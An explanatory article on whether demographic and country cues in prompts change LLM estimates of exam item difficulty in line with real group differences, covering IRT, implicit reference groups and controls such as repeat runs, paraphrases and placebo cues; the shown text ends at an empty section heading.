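# Demographic and Contextual Cues in AI-Assisted Assessment: Do They Track Real Differences Between Students?

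## Item difficulty and why it depends on who takes the test

An item is a question or task on a test, and its difficulty is how hard students find it. Test makers use item difficulty to assemble exams and keep them comparable from year to year. They traditionally measure it by trying items out on students, but researchers have recently also used large language models (LLMs) to estimate it. An LLM is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text a user enters is called the prompt, and changing a few words of it can change the output.

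In 2003, TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, gave eighth-graders this item: "If x = −3, what is the value of −3x?" The item has five options, and the correct one is 9. A user could send it to a language model and ask what percentage of eighth-graders in Hungary would answer correctly, then send the same prompt with "the Philippines" in place of "Hungary". The words that describe the students are a cue, and only the cue differs between the two prompts. What should the second answer be?

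On this item, 69 percent of students in Hungary and 44 percent in the Philippines answered correctly, so an accurate estimate for the Philippines is 25 points lower than one for Hungary. If the user had instead asked both times for the item's difficulty on the scale that psychometricians (specialists in measuring abilities) use to calibrate tests, the two answers should normally be the same. The question "How hard is this item for students in the Philippines?" could mean either request.

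### Why test makers want an estimate early

The standard way to learn an item's difficulty is pretesting. In *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, Livingston (2020) explains that new items are usually placed in a regular exam among the scored items. Students do not know which items are new, and their answers to those items do not affect anyone's score. Livingston puts the minimum for an adequate calibration at 150 responses per item under the simplest statistical model and 250 under the next simplest, and says many experts would want more. Pilot studies can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Take Out Your Calculators*). The work has to be repeated as curricula and students change.

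An estimate that needs only the item's text would be useful well before the pretest. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) mentions building parallel forms of an exam and filling the item banks for adaptive tests. Adaptive tests choose each student's next item to suit the ability shown so far, so they need enough items at every difficulty level. Even a rough estimate would be useful. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that statisticians can use outside information about an item when calibrating it, which makes the result more stable when few students have answered.

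### Percent correct

The older measure of difficulty is percent correct, the share of a group of students who answer an item correctly. In *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*, Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues (2025) use it country by country, excluding students who skipped the item or never reached it. They call this figure "item difficulty", which can confuse newcomers because a high "difficulty" means an easy item.

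Percent correct describes an item and a group together. The −3x item had a percent correct of 84 in Hong Kong, 65 in the United States and 9 in Norway. Nor does one country lead another by a fixed margin. These are five of the algebra items that TIMSS released from the same 2003 test:

| Item | Hungary | Philippines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of −3x when x = −3 | 69 | 44 | 25 |
| What k stands for in k + (k + 2) + (k + 4) = 84 | 31 | 25 | 6 |
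| Find y from x + 3y = 11 and 2x + 3y = 13 | 47 | 35 | 12 |
| Solve 4(x + 5) = 80 | 70 | 22 | 48 |
| Which statement is true if L = 4, K = 6, M = 24 | 79 | 25 | 54 |

In *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1993, Hambleton and Jones (2025) put this dependence on the group first among the weaknesses of the classical approach. The more able the sample, the easier an item looks. They think the approach can still work, since test makers used it to produce thousands of excellent tests by making sure that the students in the trial resembled those who would sit the exam.

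### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that tries to separate the item from the group. Each model gives the chance that one student answers one item correctly, from the student's ability and some properties of the item. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(θ) is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and that chance rises with ability.

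Real items differ in more than difficulty, and on a multiple-choice test a student who knows nothing can still guess. The three-parameter model allows for both:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near b. The guessing parameter c is the chance of success that remains for students of very low ability. With c = 0 and a = 1, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. When c is above zero, a student with θ = b has a better than even chance of success, (1 + c)/2, which is 60 percent if c is 0.2. Some textbooks, including Hambleton and Jones's, also multiply a by a constant scaling factor D. The calculations below set D to 1.

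### One item, two groups

Under the one-parameter formula, a student at ability +0.5 has a 62 percent chance of answering an item with b = 0 correctly, since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and the chance is 1/1.61. For a student at −0.5, exp(0.5) is about 1.65, and the chance is 1/2.65, or 38 percent. A class made up entirely of students at +0.5 would therefore show 62 percent correct, and a class of students at −0.5 would show 38 percent, even though the item and its b are the same for both classes.

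Members of a real group differ in ability, so the group's percent correct is the average of P(θ) over all its members. If the two groups' abilities follow bell curves centered at +0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, their percentages move a little closer together, to about 60 and 40.

The same difference in ability can also produce very different gaps in percent correct. If the item given to the two uniform classes has a discrimination of 2, 73 percent of one class and 27 percent of the other answer correctly. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 56 and 44 percent. If the item is very hard, with b = 3 and a = 1, they are 8 and 3 percent, because hardly anyone in either class can do it. This explains some of the unevenness in the TIMSS table. The item about k has four options, so blind guessing would give 25 percent correct, and neither country did much better than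 that.

Hambleton and Jones draw a single curve above two groups of students. The curve gives the chance of answering an item correctly at each level of ability, and that chance does not depend on how many members of a group are at that level. Classical statistics would still make the item look easier in the higher-ability group. TIMSS applies the same idea in its scoring. *TIMSS Achievement Scaling Methodology* (Bezirhan and von Davier, 2024) explains that analysts hold each item's parameters equal across countries and let each country have its own distribution of ability. This assumes that once a student's ability is known, the student's country adds nothing to the prediction of how the student will answer.

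The assumption that b stays the same across groups can fail. Hambleton and Jones say it holds only when the model fits the data, and the model does not seem to fit the −3x item very well. Only 9 percent of Norwegian eighth-graders answered that item correctly, compared with 16 percent of South African ones, yet on another algebra item (find y if x − y = 5 and x/2 = 3) the Norwegians did much better, 55 percent to 30. Blind guessing on the −3x item would have given 20 percent, so some wrong option must have attracted many Norwegian students. Psychometricians call it differential item functioning (DIF) when students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly.

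The second condition for b to stay the same from group to group is that its values are on a common scale. The zero on the ability scale is a convention, and Livingston notes that test makers usually put it at the average of some chosen population. Suppose two countries calibrate the same item separately, each with zero at its own students' average. If one country's average is +0.5 on a common scale and the other's is −0.5, an item with b = 0 on that scale comes out at −0.5 in the first country and +0.5 in the second, although it behaves identically in both. This is why van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, insist on linking, which converts parameters from separate calibrations to one scale.

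### What a cue should change

"How hard is this for students in X?" therefore has at least two reasonable readings. It can mean percent correct, which should change with X wherever groups differ in ability, so an estimate that stays the same is wrong. It can also mean b on a common scale, which should be the same across groups. An estimate of b that follows the group's average ability is wrong because it treats that ability as a property of the item. The exception is an item that works differently for the group. Its b does differ, so a cue should change the estimate for that item while leaving most others alone.

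Many prompts do not specify whether difficulty means the percentage of students who answer correctly or the item response theory parameter b. A request to rate an item's difficulty from 1 to 10 "for students in Finland" could mean either, so a language model has to interpret it. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compared ratings of this kind with b for items from Brazil's national high school exam. When ratings are compared with b, a model should mostly ignore the country's name, even though a lower or higher rating might look sensible to a reader thinking of percent correct.

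### Three jobs for a language model

A prompt may also describe students in tasks other than estimating difficulty, and how that description should affect the model's answer depends on the task.

In the first job, the language model estimates how difficult an item is. It may give a percentage or a rating, or pick the harder of two items. Acquaye and colleagues, for example, asked for the percentage of students in a given grade who would solve a problem. The cue names a population, and anyone with the test results can check the model's claim about that population.

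In the second job, the language model takes the test as a simulated student, prompted to answer as a described student would. Acquaye and colleagues also did this, with classrooms in which 25 percent of the simulated students were "Below Basic" on the scale of the main US national assessment, 35 percent "Basic", 25 percent "Proficient" and 15 percent "Advanced". They scored the answers, calculated the share that were correct and fitted a Rasch model to the results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simpler cue in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, telling language models to act as a lower-, medium- or higher-proficiency test-taker in English.

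When a language model simulates a student, it should sometimes give wrong answers to items it can solve, such as −3 times −3. If the simulated student has ability −0.5 and the item has difficulty b = 0, the model should be wrong in about 62 of 100 runs, preferably making the same kinds of errors as real students. Checking whether the simulation works therefore requires looking at the pattern across many replies.

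In the third job, the language model marks work a student has already done. Brant and colleagues count scoring written answers among the uses that researchers have studied most. The written answer is itself the evidence of the student's performance. Students wrote their own answers to the item "If 4(x + 5) = 80, then x =", and the TIMSS scoring guide gives credit for 15 and none for 25, 60 or 71. In Hungary 70 percent of students earned the point, compared with 22 percent in the Philippines. A judge of difficulty should reproduce that 48-point difference, but a marker should ignore it, because a student who writes 15 has earned the point in either country.

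So the cue "a struggling eighth-grader" should lower an estimate of percent correct and make a simulated student err more often, but it should not change the mark for a finished answer of this kind. A language model that always responded to the phrase by expecting less would be right in the first two tasks but unfair when marking.

### Measuring the quality of an estimate

Studies of difficulty estimation mostly report two figures. Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, measures how well two orderings agree. Put the items in order of estimated difficulty and again in order of true difficulty, and let d be the difference between an item's two positions. With N items and no ties,

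ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

where Σ means the sum over all items. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and around 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far the estimates are from the truth in the units of the scale. Square each item's error, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √(Σ(y − ŷ)² / N)

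where y is the true value and ŷ the estimate. Lower is better, and a few large errors weigh more than many small ones.

A poor estimator can score well on either RMSE or rank correlation. Brant and colleagues include a baseline that gives every item the average difficulty. Its RMSE is only 1.19 on their ten-point scale, but its rank correlation is zero because it doesn't distinguish easy items from hard ones. Rank correlation, in turn, ignores any error that is the same for every item.

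The TIMSS figures show how a cue can affect rank correlation and RMSE differently. If a language model gave the exact Hungarian results when the prompt named the Philippines, its rank correlation with the true Philippine figures would be about 0.55 and its RMSE about 31 percentage points on twelve of the released algebra items, including the five in the table. If it responded to the cue by subtracting 28 points (the average gap) from every estimate, the RMSE would drop to about 14, but the rank correlation would still be 0.55 because subtracting the same amount from every item doesn't change their order. To do better on either measure, the model would have to adjust items by different amounts, since the gap between the two countries was 48 points for solving 4(x + 5) = 80 and only 6 for the meaning of k.

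## Whom a model has in mind when the prompt names no students

A teacher may paste in a question and ask how hard it is from 1 to 10, without saying who or where the students are. The rating will still suit some students better than others. Brant and colleagues warn that models that ignore context may reinforce a single "implicit reference group". The term means the kind of student a model's judgement fits when the prompt describes none. It describes only the model's output. Ratings can fit strong students even if nothing inside the model represents a student.

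If a model's difficulty ratings fit strong students, a teacher who relies on those ratings for a weaker class will set tests that are too hard.

### Ratings of Brazilian exam questions

Brant and colleagues had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 multiple-choice questions from the 2017 to 2022 editions of ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. The models all date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current ones. The researchers translated every question into English and replaced pictures with written descriptions. They tried eight prompts. In the shortest, they asked only how difficult "the following exam question" is, without mentioning Brazil or students. Two of the others describe the students (one as the average student who will take the exam, the other as Brazilians in their last year of high school), so not all the results come from prompts without student cues.

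The official difficulty of each item is its b from the three-parameter model. To compare b with ratings from 1 to 10, the researchers converted it:

D = 1 + 9(b + 3)/6

An item with b = −3 gets a 1, an item with b = 0 gets a 5.5 and an item with b = 3 gets a 10, so each unit of b adds 1.5 points within that range. Items with b below −3 also get a 1, and items with b above 3 also get a 10.

With the best prompt for each model, seven of the ten had rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.37. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.20, and Qwen-3 and Llama-3 had about 0.1. The highest correlation for any model and prompt was 0.41, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All ten models rated the items too easy on average, o3 by about 3 points, GPT-4o by about 1.8 and the rest by about 1. Every model had a higher RMSE than the average-difficulty baseline, which had 1.19. Llama-3 came closest with 1.40, mostly because its ratings stayed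 near the middle.

The paper's appendix prints identical results for GPT-4o and o3 under all eight prompts. The GPT-4o table is probably wrong, because its figures match the main text's results for o3 (an RMSE of 2.25 and a correlation of 0.31), not those for GPT-4o (2.06 and 0.32), so the prompt comparisons below leave GPT-4o out.

### Four more exams, and newer models

ENEM might be unusual, or the translation might have hurt. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found much the same on four exams in English. They gave 21 models each question together with its correct answer and asked how difficult it was. Without any description of a student, the average rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.28:

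| Exam | Items | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 |
| SAT math | 1,385 | 0.41 |

Stronger models did not always predict difficulty better. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged only 0.34. The predictions also clustered at the easy end of the scale, while the real difficulties were spread out. The models' predictions were closer to each other than to the student data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent noise, and many models seem to err in a similar direction.

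*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* also tested models, up to GPT-5.4, on reading and writing items labelled easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 classified 92 percent of the medium items and 57 percent of the hard ones as easy. GPT-5 labelled no items hard. GPT-4.1 again did better, identifying 43 percent of the hard items.

### Fractions that look easy

The clearest case of items that look easier than they are comes from Indonesia. La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026), in *The "Easy Trap"*, compared ratings from four AI systems with the answers of 770 second-year undergraduates at one public university. The test had 32 arithmetic items at grade 3–7 level, and each system rated every item five times on a scale from 1 to 100.

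Rank correlations with IRT difficulty ran from 0.52 to 0.70, higher than almost all of those in the two larger studies. The failures were concentrated in the eleven fraction items. Only 34.2 percent of the students could work out 100 ÷ ½, yet no system rated its difficulty above 18, and the average rating was 12.3. The correct answer is 200, and common wrong answers were 50 and 100. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, and a student who halves 100 instead of dividing it by a half gets 50, which fits that belief.

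Differences in how raters use the 1–100 scale cannot explain all of this. The systems rated 12/15 ÷ 4/15 at 13.25 on average, slightly higher than 100 ÷ ½, although 55 percent of the students got 12/15 ÷ 4/15 right. A rater who merely avoids high numbers would still rate the harder item higher.

La Hadi and colleagues think the models judge an item's difficulty by when schools teach it. Fractions come early in the curriculum, so the models rate them as easy, however well undergraduates do on them. This explanation competes with the idea that the models have able students in mind, but the two are hard to separate, because a student who has mastered everything the curriculum has covered so far is an able student and would have no trouble with 100 ÷ ½.

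### An able student or a different scale?

Low difficulty ratings are not enough to establish that the implicit reference group is a strong student, as the ENEM results show. Ability and difficulty enter the formulas only as θ − b, so lowering b by two units has the same effect as raising θ by two units. On average, o3 underestimated difficulty by 3 points, which is two units of b. One would expect this error from a rater who pictured students two units above the average, roughly the top 2 or 3 percent if abilities have a standard deviation of 1. But a rater who pictured average students and used high numbers sparingly would make the same error.

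The conversion from b to the 1–10 scale may also account for some of the gap. One of the ENEM prompts defines 1 as a question that almost all students answer correctly and 10 as one that almost none do. Suppose a five-option item has b = 0, a discrimination of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.2, and the examinees' abilities follow a bell curve centered at zero. Then 60 percent of them will answer correctly. A rater who knew this and spread the scale evenly over the percentages would answer 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, but the official conversion gives 5.5. The rater would therefore seem to underestimate the item's difficulty by 0.9 points, about as much as eight of the ten models did on average. This effect alone is too small to explain o3's gap of 3 points.

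Li and colleagues' medical items have a similar mismatch. Their difficulty values go up to 1.3, but the prompts in the appendix ask for a number between 0 and 1.0. This doesn't affect the rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the items. For the same reason, a rater's habit of giving low numbers cannot explain why those correlations are so weak. A reference group of strong students cannot explain it either, at least under the Rasch model, in which the order of the items is the same for strong and weak students.

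One way to test the able-student reading is to tell the model to consider average students and see whether the underestimation goes away. The ENEM prompts allow a rough version of this. The second-shortest prompt names the exam, asks for the difficulty "for the average student who will take the exam" and defines the ends of the scale as described above. Here are the eight models with usable results for both prompts:

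| Model | Correlation, shortest prompt | Correlation, average student | RMSE, shortest prompt | RMSE, average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.41 | 2.12 | 2.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.34 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
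| Qwen-3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.66 | 1.60 |

The order of the items improved for every model, though only slightly for Llama-3. The size of the errors, measured by RMSE, fell for four models, rose for three and stayed the same for one. If the ratings were low mainly because they reflected the wrong group of students, this prompt should have helped more than it did. The prompt changes the description of the students, the name of the exam and the definition of the scale all at once, so any of the three could explain the better ordering.

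A longer prompt lowered o3's RMSE much further, from 3.83 to 2.25. Its instructions are to estimate the percentage of correct answers, convert that to a score and then add at most two points for each of four features, such as the number of steps required. These additions can only raise a rating. Much of o3's error therefore depends on how the prompt has the model calculate the rating, which suggests that the scale matters at least as much as the imagined student.

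There is, however, some evidence that GPT-5 rates items for good students by default. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* also had models rate items in the role of a weak, average or good student, and GPT-5 scored nearly the same with no role as it did as a good student. On medium items, its F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed items and false alarms) was 0.09 with no role, 0.08 as a good student, 0.28 as an average student and 0.41 as a weak one. But GPT-5 already rated nearly every item easy with no role, so telling it to be a good student could hardly lower its ratings further. These runs also used the same 1,338 SAT items as Li and colleagues and had nearly identical baseline correlations, so they should not count as a second, independent finding.

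### Is the model its own reference group?

Alternatively, a model may rate items by its own chance of getting them wrong. The reference group would then be the model itself, and its ability would be high. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) placed 11 models on the same ability scale as American students, using 489 items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main US national assessment. When not told to behave like a student in a particular grade, the strong general-purpose models beat the average student in grades 4, 8 and 12. So a strong model's default "student" is above average when the model takes a test, and this result doesn't depend on how the model uses a rating scale.

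Ratings, by contrast, have little to do with a model's own errors. Li and colleagues paired items that a model answered incorrectly with items it answered correctly, and found that the model rated the missed item as harder 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5 reached 67 percent. Strong models also make few errors. On the medical exam, more than 90 percent of the models solved 70 percent of the items that were hardest for people. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* points out that very little can be learned about which items are harder from a model that answers almost everything correctly.

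### Comparing uncued output with real people

A more direct method is to collect judgements from people of known backgrounds and see whose judgements the uncued output resembles. Researchers have mostly done this with text annotation, such as rating how offensive a comment is. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used two versions of the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, but the design is still useful.

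In the first version, they asked the models to rate comments for offensiveness and politeness on five-point scales, without describing an annotator. They then measured how far each rating was from those of individual human annotators and used a regression to relate this distance to the annotators' age, gender, race, occupation and education. For offensiveness, the models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from those of Black annotators than from those of White annotators, and the distance grew by 0.01 points with each year of age. Gender made no significant difference. For politeness, the models' ratings were also further from those of people who had not finished high school than from those of most better-educated groups, but people without a high school diploma supplied only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings.

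The second version compares output with and without a cue. The researchers described an annotator in the prompt and measured how much the ratings changed. If telling a model to answer as a man changes its ratings less than telling it to answer as a non-binary person, its default is presumably closer to "man". GPT-4o showed this pattern for offensiveness (an average change of 0.18 for a man and 0.29 for a non-binary person), but not for politeness.

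The second version relies on the model's idea of a group, which may be wrong. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were clearly further from those of real Black annotators than from those of White annotators. Yet describing a Black annotator in the prompt changed its ratings by 0.22 points on average, hardly more than the 0.18 for a White annotator. If a model ignored such cues altogether, its ratings would not change for any group, so every group would appear to be its default.

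Schäfer and colleagues also added placebo cues, such as height, star sign and house number, that should make no difference. These changed the ratings too, sometimes by more than the demographic details did, although no particular height or star sign had a consistent effect. The measure of change ignores direction, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, so ordinary variation between runs adds to it. They concluded that neither model had a clear default persona.

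Newer work supports the results on race, education and gender. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and found that, without a cue, all of them matched White and college-educated annotators best, and matched men and women equally well. Most models trained to follow instructions were closest to the youngest annotators, while models without that training were generally closest to the oldest. So the default depends partly on the final stages of training, and it may change between versions.

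Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, examined about 220,000 annotations from five datasets. The only demographic gap in how often models and annotators agreed that appeared in all five was between White and Black annotators. Gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether a model and a person chose the same label, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of explanatory power) of 0.015. Adding how contentious the text was, how readily the annotator took offence and how far the annotator agreed with others in the same group raised it to 0.213. A model may look as if it defaults to one group partly because that group's members agree with each other more.

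### Default cultures

Evidence partly supports the common assumption that models default to American culture when a prompt gives no cultural cue, but the results vary with the model and the question. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that when a prompt named no culture, 33 percent of Gemma-2-9B's answers fit the United States best and 27 percent the United Kingdom. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found that without a cultural cue, metaphors for time, death and freedom leaned towards the American versions, but those for family did not. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), the United States was not the closest culture to any model's default, and the closest for Qwen-32B, which a Chinese company developed, was China.

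This last study used the indirect method, counting how often an answer changed after the user added "I am from ..." and a country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) also measured distances from real countries' answers, and its results show how misleading the indirect method can be. GPT-5's uncued survey answers were 87 units from those of the United States and at least 187 from those of the other five countries. When the prompt asked for French answers, GPT-5's answers moved closer to those of the United States, at 75 units, and were 159 units from those of France.

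The format of the task matters too. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how well three models reproduced the norms of Anglophone and other countries when the prompt supplied no cultural evidence. The gap was 22 to 26 points in free writing but at most 11 in multiple choice, where one model showed no gap. A difficulty rating is a number from a fixed range, which is closer to multiple choice, so a cultural default might be weaker there. Even a model with American views on politeness may not produce difficulty ratings that fit American eighth-graders.

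### What a direct test on exam items would need

None of these exam studies compared uncued ratings with the results of separate groups of students, though the data to do so exist. Acquaye and colleagues collected 631 NAEP math items for grades 4, 8 and 12, with student results broken down by demographic group. A researcher could ask a model what percentage of students in a grade would answer each item correctly, without naming any other group, and compare the estimates with each group's actual percentages. Asking for percentages would also remove most of the doubt about the scale.

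The comparison would have to separate the level of the estimates from their pattern across items. Suppose a model's estimates followed the Philippine results exactly but were all 30 points too high. For the five TIMSS items tabulated earlier, the model would estimate 74, 55, 65, 52 and 55. These figures are 30 points from the Philippine results but only about 18, on average, from the Hungarian ones, so Hungary would look like the reference group. Any model that overestimates students in general will seem to match the highest-scoring group. If the researcher first subtracts each list's average from its figures, the distance from the Philippine results drops to zero, while the distance from the Hungarian results stays at about 18.

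## How to tell a meaningful shift from noise

Suppose a language model estimates that 62 percent of students will answer an item correctly, and its estimate falls to 55 percent when the prompt adds that the students are in Romania. The drop may reflect real information about Romanian students that the model learned in training. But adding any words to the prompt might have lowered the estimate, and the original prompt might have produced 55 percent on a second run.

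The model's plasticity is the size of such a change, whether or not the change is correct. Tracking is a stricter standard, which requires the change to match the real difference between the groups in direction, size and pattern across items.

### The parts of a rating

If a researcher tries several cues on several items and runs every prompt more than once, each rating splits into parts:

rating = overall average + item effect + cue effect + item-by-cue effect + run-to-run error

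The item effect is how far an item's ratings lie above or below the overall average, whatever the cue. The cue effect is how far a cue raises or lowers the ratings of all items on average. The item-by-cue effect is the extra amount by which a cue changes one item's ratings. Run-to-run error is the difference between the rating in a single reply and the average rating across many replies to the same prompt. It arises because models normally choose each word partly at random.

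In the five TIMSS items tabulated earlier, Hungary leads the Philippines by 29 points on average, so changing the country in the prompt from Hungary to the Philippines should lower accurate estimates by an average of 29 points. This average is the difference between the two cue effects. The gap is 19 points wider than average for solving 4(x + 5) = 80 and 23 points narrower for the meaning of k, and these departures belong to the item-by-cue effect. A model could get the average right from the general fact that Hungary scores higher, but to get the departures right it needs information about which items Philippine students find especially hard.

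With one run per prompt, an oddly low rating for one item under one cue could be an item-by-cue effect or run-to-run error, with no way to tell which. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects models' test scores, used a single run per version and so treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound. Repeated measurements can separate stable effects from temporary ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyzes survey data in which people answered the same questions twice. Leaving aside differences between the questions themselves, 55 percent of the variation came from stable reactions of particular people to particular questions and 38 percent from temporary fluctuations, which a single survey could not have told apart.

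### Repeat the prompt

The simplest control is to send the same prompt several times and see how much the replies differ. If single replies have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked four models how appropriate people in each of 90 societies would find 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. It ran every prompt five times and compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. For GPT-5.4, only 59 percent of the variation between societies in the five-run averages was repeatable. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was 94 percent, yet its estimates matched the real differences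 between societies slightly less well than the other three models' estimates did, so a repeatable difference can still be wrong.

Some settings remove all randomness. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports no variation between runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, and warns that such figures understate the true variation. These figures also don't measure how the model would react to a slightly different prompt.

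### Reword it

The next control is a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. Separately, they paraphrased one sentence in each question. A small version of the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1 percent after the paraphrase. That difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9 percent alone is not evidence of gender bias. A larger model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

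A paraphrase used as a baseline for a cue's effect has to change about as much text as the cue does. Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens (words and word fragments) that a paraphrase changed from 5 to 60 percent, and on one question the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent. A one-word cue would therefore seem to have little effect if compared with a paraphrase of the whole prompt, and a long description of a student would seem to have a large effect if compared with a one-word paraphrase.

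They also showed why comparing an edit only with repeated runs of the same prompt is not enough. They edited 100 patient descriptions in four ways: swapping gender words, removing them, adding hesitant phrases and adding colorful language. Two Llama models answered three questions about each patient's care, which gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of these, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did. But in 12 of those 14, including both that involved swapping gender words, the edit did not clearly change the answers more than a paraphrase did.

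This control might be too strict to detect any effect. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender words and asked the models whether the patient was male. The two models changed 87 and 96 percent of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. With 100 patients, the test could still miss weaker effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning makes the test too strict. A cue that fails this test may therefore still have an effect that the experiment has not shown.

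Researchers also need to vary the wording of the cue, because with only one wording they cannot tell an effect of "Romania" from an effect of the sentence around it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found nine common ways to put a demographic group into a prompt, including a direct "You are a...", a mock interview, and a name such as "Ms. Garcia". *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) had already found that prompt wording had a strong influence across seven datasets.

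Prompt wording does not always matter so much. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained about 90 percent of the variation in scores, and the wording explained less than 1 percent. But these shares depend on the choice of personas. This study compared personas of different intensity, so scores differed a lot between them. Personas from two countries with similar results would differ much less, and the persona would then explain a smaller share of the variation.

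### Add a placebo

Unlike a paraphrase, a cue adds new information to the prompt. A placebo cue, which adds an arbitrary detail instead, tests whether any new information would have had the same effect. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test for prompts about culture and compared earlier studies to drug trials without a placebo group. Researchers in those studies named a country in the prompt and attributed the change in answers to the country, although an arbitrary detail might have changed them just as much.

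The researchers used nine kinds of cue. Four had a clear link to culture: country, personal name, favorite food and words for relatives. The other five were placebos: a disease, a hobby, a favorite programming language, a favorite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 versions, and each version appeared in five wordings. They combined these with 50 questions from each of four datasets, two on matters that differ between cultures and two that should not have depended on culture. That made 270,000 prompts per model. For each question, they measured how much the answers varied across the 30 versions of a cue.

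If a model uses cultural cues sensibly, its answers should vary most when a cultural cue accompanies a cultural question, and very little otherwise. Of the four models, only GPT-4 came close to this pattern, but it was inconsistent on a set of moral questions. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with placebo cues as with cultural ones. On science questions, where a country should make no difference, a cue changed as many as 15 of Llama 3's 50 answers. Naming India changed 7 answers, while mentioning a taste for biryani changed 14.

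All four models are now old, and GPT-4's results suggest that stronger models may handle irrelevant details better. The published abstract limits the criticism to models that are "not sufficiently stable" when a prompt contains arbitrary cues. The only way to find out whether a newer model is stable is to run the placebo on it.

A good placebo is hard to choose because even a seemingly irrelevant detail can change what a question appears to be about. When the prompt mentioned someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama 3 rated a sentence about picking a neighbor's roses as acceptable, based on its grammar. When the prompt mentioned Java instead, it rated the sentence as unacceptable, based on the act it described. For exam items, a favorite programming language would be a poor placebo on a computing test, and a house number might interfere with arithmetic. The placebo should also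 have the same form as the real cue. If the real cues are "students in Romania" and "students in Finland", a suitable pair might be "students whose school has a green door" and "students whose school has a blue door".

### Compare the cue with all three

A real cue should change the ratings more than a repeat, a paraphrase or a placebo does. The consistency of the direction also matters. Suppose a placebo raises half of a model's estimates by 4 points and lowers the other half by 4, while a country name lowers all of them by 4. The average size of the change is 4 points in both cases, but only the country name has a cue effect. Schäfer and colleagues' placebos behaved somewhat like the placebo in this example. Researchers should therefore compare the average signed change as well as the average size.

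A shift that passes all these controls shows only that the model responds to the cue. A shift caused by a stereotype can pass them easily, because a stereotype moves the ratings consistently in one direction.

### Regress the predicted gap on the real gap

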